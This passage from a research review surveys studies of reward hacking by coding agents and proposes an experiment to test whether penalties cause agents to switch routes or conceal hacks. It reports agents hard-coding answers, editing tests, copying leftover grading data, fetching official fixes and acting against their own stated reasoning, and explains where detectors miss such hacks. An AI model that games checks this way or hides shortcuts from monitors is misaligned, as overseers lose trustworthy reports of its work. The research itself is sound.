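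A drop in $d$ doesn't always mean concealment, though. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used the same kind of impossible tasks to compare how well monitors caught the hacks of different models after reward-hacking training. The gap between models mostly disappeared on the 70 repair tasks that every model had hacked. The models had been hacking different tasks, some of which were easier to monitor. A developer who compares detection rates before and after a penalty should therefore compare them on the same tasks.

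Impossible tasks are also an imperfect measure of cheating, because the same model could seem to abstain or cheat constantly depending on the wording of the prompt. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under one set of instructions and 1 percent under a stricter set. Letting agents end the attempt by asking for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the repair tasks from 54 to 9 percent.

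Agents also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, whereas Gui found cheating concentrated on the hardest tasks. A likely reason is that an impossible task has no honest solution whatever its difficulty, so added difficulty only makes the shortcut harder to find. These tasks also can't detect agents that look up the official fix. Zhong and colleagues kept an altered repair task only if that fix failed its tests, so an agent that fetched it would fail too and be counted as honest.

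### Three detectors and a human check

Most of the problems in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) had honest solutions. The agents worked on 154 hard contest problems in a folder that contained most of the tests, which they could read and edit. The researchers held back 30 percent of the tests, up to ten per problem. They compared these hidden tests, a judge and a simple check for edited test files as ways to detect hacks, then reviewed the flagged submissions by hand. The three commercial agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

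Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. On review, seven were hacks and three were crude rules that happened to fit most of the cases. The other four were honest mistakes, mainly programs that were correct but too slow. But three of Claude's crude rules passed the hidden tests as well as the visible ones. Some of its hard-coded solutions covered so few cases that they failed the visible tests too, so a developer who examined only passing submissions would have missed them.

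The check for edited files did worst. Only Gemini changed or deleted test files, and each time its solution was correct. Usually it deleted the test script after passing, apparently to tidy up. In one case it removed a time limit from the script, which the team counted as a hack. Codex and Claude hard-coded answers in 11 submissions without touching the test files. In this environment, a penalty on test edits would have penalized only correct programs.

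The GPT-5 judge was the best of the detectors. On ordinary problems, it raised one false alarm and missed no hack that the team knew of. Its other errors came on nine problems whose tests reject some correct answers, where people could also disagree about what counts as cheating. The team read 27 submissions closely and only spot-checked the unflagged ones, so it could easily have missed a hack that no detector flagged.

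Judges have more trouble with larger jobs than with short contest solutions. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests whether models can rebuild whole programs. When the three stronger models had internet access, a majority of nine judges flagged 20 to 36 percent of those models' tasks, but the judges disagreed with one another on 40 to 57 percent.

Better hidden tests would help with special-casing. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write new tests for each attempt after reading its code and the task description. They keep a test only if the official solution passes it and a second model confirms that the description requires the behaviour. Of 4,487 attempts that had passed the existing tests across five benchmarks, 34.4 percent failed the new ones. Many of these failures were probably ordinary oversights, so this isn't a hacking rate, but it shows how much a fixed set of tests can miss.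 A copy of the official solution would still pass every test that this method keeps.

### Correct answers that the agent didn't work out

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives an example of the same gap. A task asks the agent to search a large log for certain identifiers. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a leftover folder of grading data and copied the identifiers from there. The output was correct, so a grader that recomputed the answer accepted it. Only the record of which files the agent had opened revealed the shortcut.

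Thaman tested 13 models on longer jobs of this kind, such as cleaning data or speeding up a program, which could be done honestly or through shortcuts. Thaman identified cheating by applying fixed rules to each run's log. Cheating rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All 13 models cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but required more work to solve honestly, though the two Claude models' increases, to 1.8 and 1.2 percent, could have been due to chance. A cheating rate of zero on tasks a model can manage is therefore weak evidence that it won't cheat on other tasks.

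Thaman also hardened the environment by removing leftover files, moving the grader out of reach and checking intermediate steps. The measured cheating rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success hardly changed. However, the rules used to detect cheating list known shortcuts, much as a training penalty does, so they would miss any shortcut not on the list. Removing the grading folder also leaves the rule about that folder with nothing to detect. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed hacks, but with a sample that small, the rules could still be missing hacks in as many as 6 percent of unflagged runs. That is about the size of the drop in the measured cheating rate.

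Look-ups matter much more on benchmarks built from public repositories. Cursor had an auditing agent review 731 SWE-bench Pro attempts without being told which had passed. Claude Opus 4.8 had made the attempts at its highest effort setting. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the model had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of the successful attempts, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the repository's history. When Cursor removed the history and restricted network access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

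Look-ups account for about 55 percentage points of the original 87.1 percent pass rate, but closing the routes lowered it by only 14 points. If the honest passes stayed as they were, the model solved about three quarters of the looked-up tasks by itself once it had to. In that case, a developer who estimated hacking from the drop in score would have put it at about a quarter of its true level. The 63 percent figure, however, is a poor guide to how far cheating inflated the score.

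After developers harden the environment, the number of successful look-ups is even less informative, because none can succeed. In Gui's sealed environment, nearly every model tested still tried to look up the answer. Developers have to count attempts to learn whether the agent has changed as well as the environment.

Rerunning a known hack can't show that a patch has closed every route to the same end. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task in which a patch blocked a Git command that revealed protected material. When the researchers replayed the recorded command, it failed as intended. But in one of seven new attempts, an agent read the material from another copy in the same environment. The replay tested only the route the developers already knew about, and a training detector has the same weakness.

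### Rates for newer models

Most of these rates describe models from 2025 or early 2026. On Anthropic's own impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45 percent of the time and the newer Claude Mythos Preview 37.5 percent, according to *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the company's report. The rate of look-ups has changed far more. Luo and colleagues audited passing attempts on SWE-bench Pro and found confirmed hacks in 24 percent of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7, 73 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then 11 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

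Part of a fall in detected hacks can come from how they are counted, because a model that stops looking up an answer may fail the task, which then drops out of the count. Luo and colleagues checked this by counting only the tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, and Fable 5's rate was still 67 percent. But they didn't give every model the same access to the network and repository history, so they don't attribute the fall to better training.

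*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), a broader benchmark, suggests that the improvement may be narrow. It gave agents opportunities to cheat on tasks in ten categories, from chess to protein design. In software engineering, cheating meant seeking out the existing fix. In the other categories, it usually meant opening a file that an honest worker would leave alone, such as a rival's answer.

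| Model | Cheating in software engineering | Average over ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% | 46% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% | 78% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% | 75% |

GPT-6 Sol never sought the existing fix but cheated in most other categories. Training aimed at look-ups in code repositories would produce this pattern, but other differences between the tasks might too, and the benchmark doesn't show how the companies trained their models. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

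Measuring cheating from written reasoning can be misleading. In one reported case, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for an assessment and wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file with its next command.

### An experiment that would separate the outcomes

To tell the three outcomes apart, researchers could penalize one route, leave a known equivalent open and score the results with detectors that had no part in training. For repair tasks, they might penalize test edits and leave special-casing open. They would first measure how often the starting model takes each route, then train four groups of models from that starting point:

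1. Both routes earn reward, with no penalty.
2. A judge penalizes test edits, and special-casing still earns reward.
3. The grader restores the test files, so edits earn nothing, and special-casing still earns reward.
4. Hidden tests determine the reward, so neither route pays.

The penalty should come from a judge or another detector that the model can fool, because otherwise concealment could not appear. The researchers would compare the files separately to count the actual edits, and would not use that comparison to set the penalty.

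Write $a$ for the share of rollouts with test edits and $b$ for the share with special-casing, with the subscript 0 for the first group and $P$ for the second. The fraction of the lost test edits that special-casing replaced is

$$\frac{b_P - b_0}{a_0 - a_P}.$$

In the invented example used earlier to illustrate displacement, this is 0.35 for hard tasks and 0.05 for easy ones. The experiment would therefore need both kinds, since easy tasks alone could make displacement look negligible.

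The third group shows whether the penalty itself matters. If special-casing rises just as much when the grader only restores the test files, the agent switched because test edits no longer earned reward, and a hard block would have had the same effect as the penalty. To measure concealment, the researchers would compare how many real test edits the judge misses in the first two groups on the same tasks. They need the unpenalized group for this comparison because Hu and colleagues found that models can leave hacks out of their reasoning even without a penalty.

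Each group would also need many training runs. If a penalty fails in 30 percent of runs, there is about a one-in-three chance that three runs will all succeed, but only a 3 percent chance that ten will.

No 2026 study appears to have done all of this with an agent that repairs software. Ward and colleagues came closest to testing displacement. They penalized one cheat and measured two others that their detector didn't cover, but they used number puzzles and a model fine-tuned on data that included cheating. For concealment, the closest study is by Wong and colleagues, who used ten runs per condition, real tests and judges that never affected the reward. But their coding environment had a single loophole, so the model had no known equivalent to switch to.

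Much of what researchers need to test this already exists. Deng and colleagues built two environments from the same pool of programming problems. One accepts a test function that the model writes, and the other accepts code that passes only the examples in the problem statement. They sampled every problem hundreds of times before training, so they know how often the starting model uses each loophole, and they can check its code against the real tests. Researchers could put both loopholes into one environment and penalize only the first. Hu and colleagues' environment already has three loopholes and a strict grader that doesn't affect the reward, so researchers would only need to add the penalty.
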